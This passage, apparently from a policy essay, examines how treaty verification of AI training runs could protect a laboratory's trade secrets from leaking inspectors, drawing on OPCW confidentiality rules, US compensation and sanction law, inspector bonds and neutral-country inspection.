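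The Chemical Weapons Convention had to address the same problem because its inspectors visit private chemical plants. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the Director-General of the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to investigate if a member state alleges a leak. The Director-General must discipline guilty staff and may waive their immunity after a serious breach. The OPCW itself isn't liable for leaks by its staff.

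Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017), a breach includes any unauthorized disclosure, whether or not the person meant to cause harm. But the Director-General considers a waiver only if the breach is serious, the investigation has established who was responsible, and someone has suffered damage as a result. The staff member can appeal. Heron's case might fail on responsibility and damage, since the laboratory could say it had the idea itself.

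A former inspector who breaches confidentiality faces a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again and the loss of financial benefits such as payments from its savings fund. A bigger salary from a rival developer could easily outweigh these penalties. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave (OPCW, 2015), which may be long enough to protect many training methods, given how fast the field moves.

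A waiver makes a prosecution possible, but some country must still have a law that applies and be willing to use it. The OPCW Preparatory Commission was still asking governments to study this question while it drafted the policy, and the final version leaves the question mostly to them. If the former inspector lives in a country outside the convention, the Director-General can do little more than encourage that country to act.

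A commission of 20 people from different regions handles disputes between a member state and the organization over a breach. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it makes recommendations, which aren't binding, although two governments in a dispute can agree beforehand to accept its decision.

The United States wasn't satisfied with these protections and added its own in 1998. Under the US Code's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999), an American company that loses a secret to an OPCW inspector can claim compensation from the US government. It must give a year's notice before filing a claim in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government uses that time to seek redress through diplomacy. If the company then presents enough evidence to support its accusation, the government has to disprove it.

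The court also considers whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This factor would help Heron a lot, because the timing might be its only evidence. Timing would be weaker evidence in AI than in chemistry, though, since several AI laboratories often pursue the same idea.

The US government can try to recover the money. If the inspector acted on instructions from their home country, it can sue that country for refusing to cover the loss. It can also impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and anyone who knowingly encouraged the leak, and for at least five years on a government that did so. It can lift the sanctions if those sanctioned pay full compensation. An inspector who deliberately leaked a secret can't get a US visa, and neither can the inspector's spouse or young children.

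This approach works for Heron because it doesn't depend on catching the inspector. Its weakness is that only the United States imposes the penalties. A small country would have more trouble deterring a powerful one, and the US president can waive sanctions on a foreign government for national security reasons.

A bond could make the penalty more predictable. Each government that sends inspectors would deposit money with a neutral institution before the visit, and an independent panel would award some or all of it to Heron after a proven leak. If Heron's training run cost $300 million and the stolen method cut that by a tenth, a rival would save $30 million on one similar run. A bond far below that wouldn't deter a government from stealing the method, though it might lead the government to choose its inspectors more carefully.

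The government should pay the bond rather than the inspector, because few inspectors would accept personal liability like the million-dollar fine in the TrueAllele dispute. The panel would need to agree on a standard of proof in advance. If it required certainty, it would never pay out the bond, and if it accepted suspicion alone, developers could use false accusations to drive inspectors away.

The inspector's home country could also promise to prosecute leaks. This would work well against someone who sold Heron's secret for personal gain, but it would be almost useless if the home government had asked for the secret, which is the case Heron fears most. Heron's own country could prosecute instead if the treaty waived immunity for leaks, but an independent official should decide when the waiver applies. Otherwise Heron's government could threaten to prosecute any inspector who found a violation.

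Another answer is to have inspectors from a neutral country read the code and run the tests, and to give the rival only their conclusions. If the inspectors lived in that country and had no immunity from its courts, a judge there could punish them much as an American judge punishes a lawyer. The rival would have to trust them to be competent and honest, so it should help choose them and write some of the tests.

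The neutral country could also host the trusted data center where inspectors repeat parts of the run. But Heron would have to send its checkpoints there, and a promise to punish a thief wouldn't bring a stolen copy back. It would be safer for the neutral staff to repeat the training at Heron, on a closed cluster that they controlled during the inspection.
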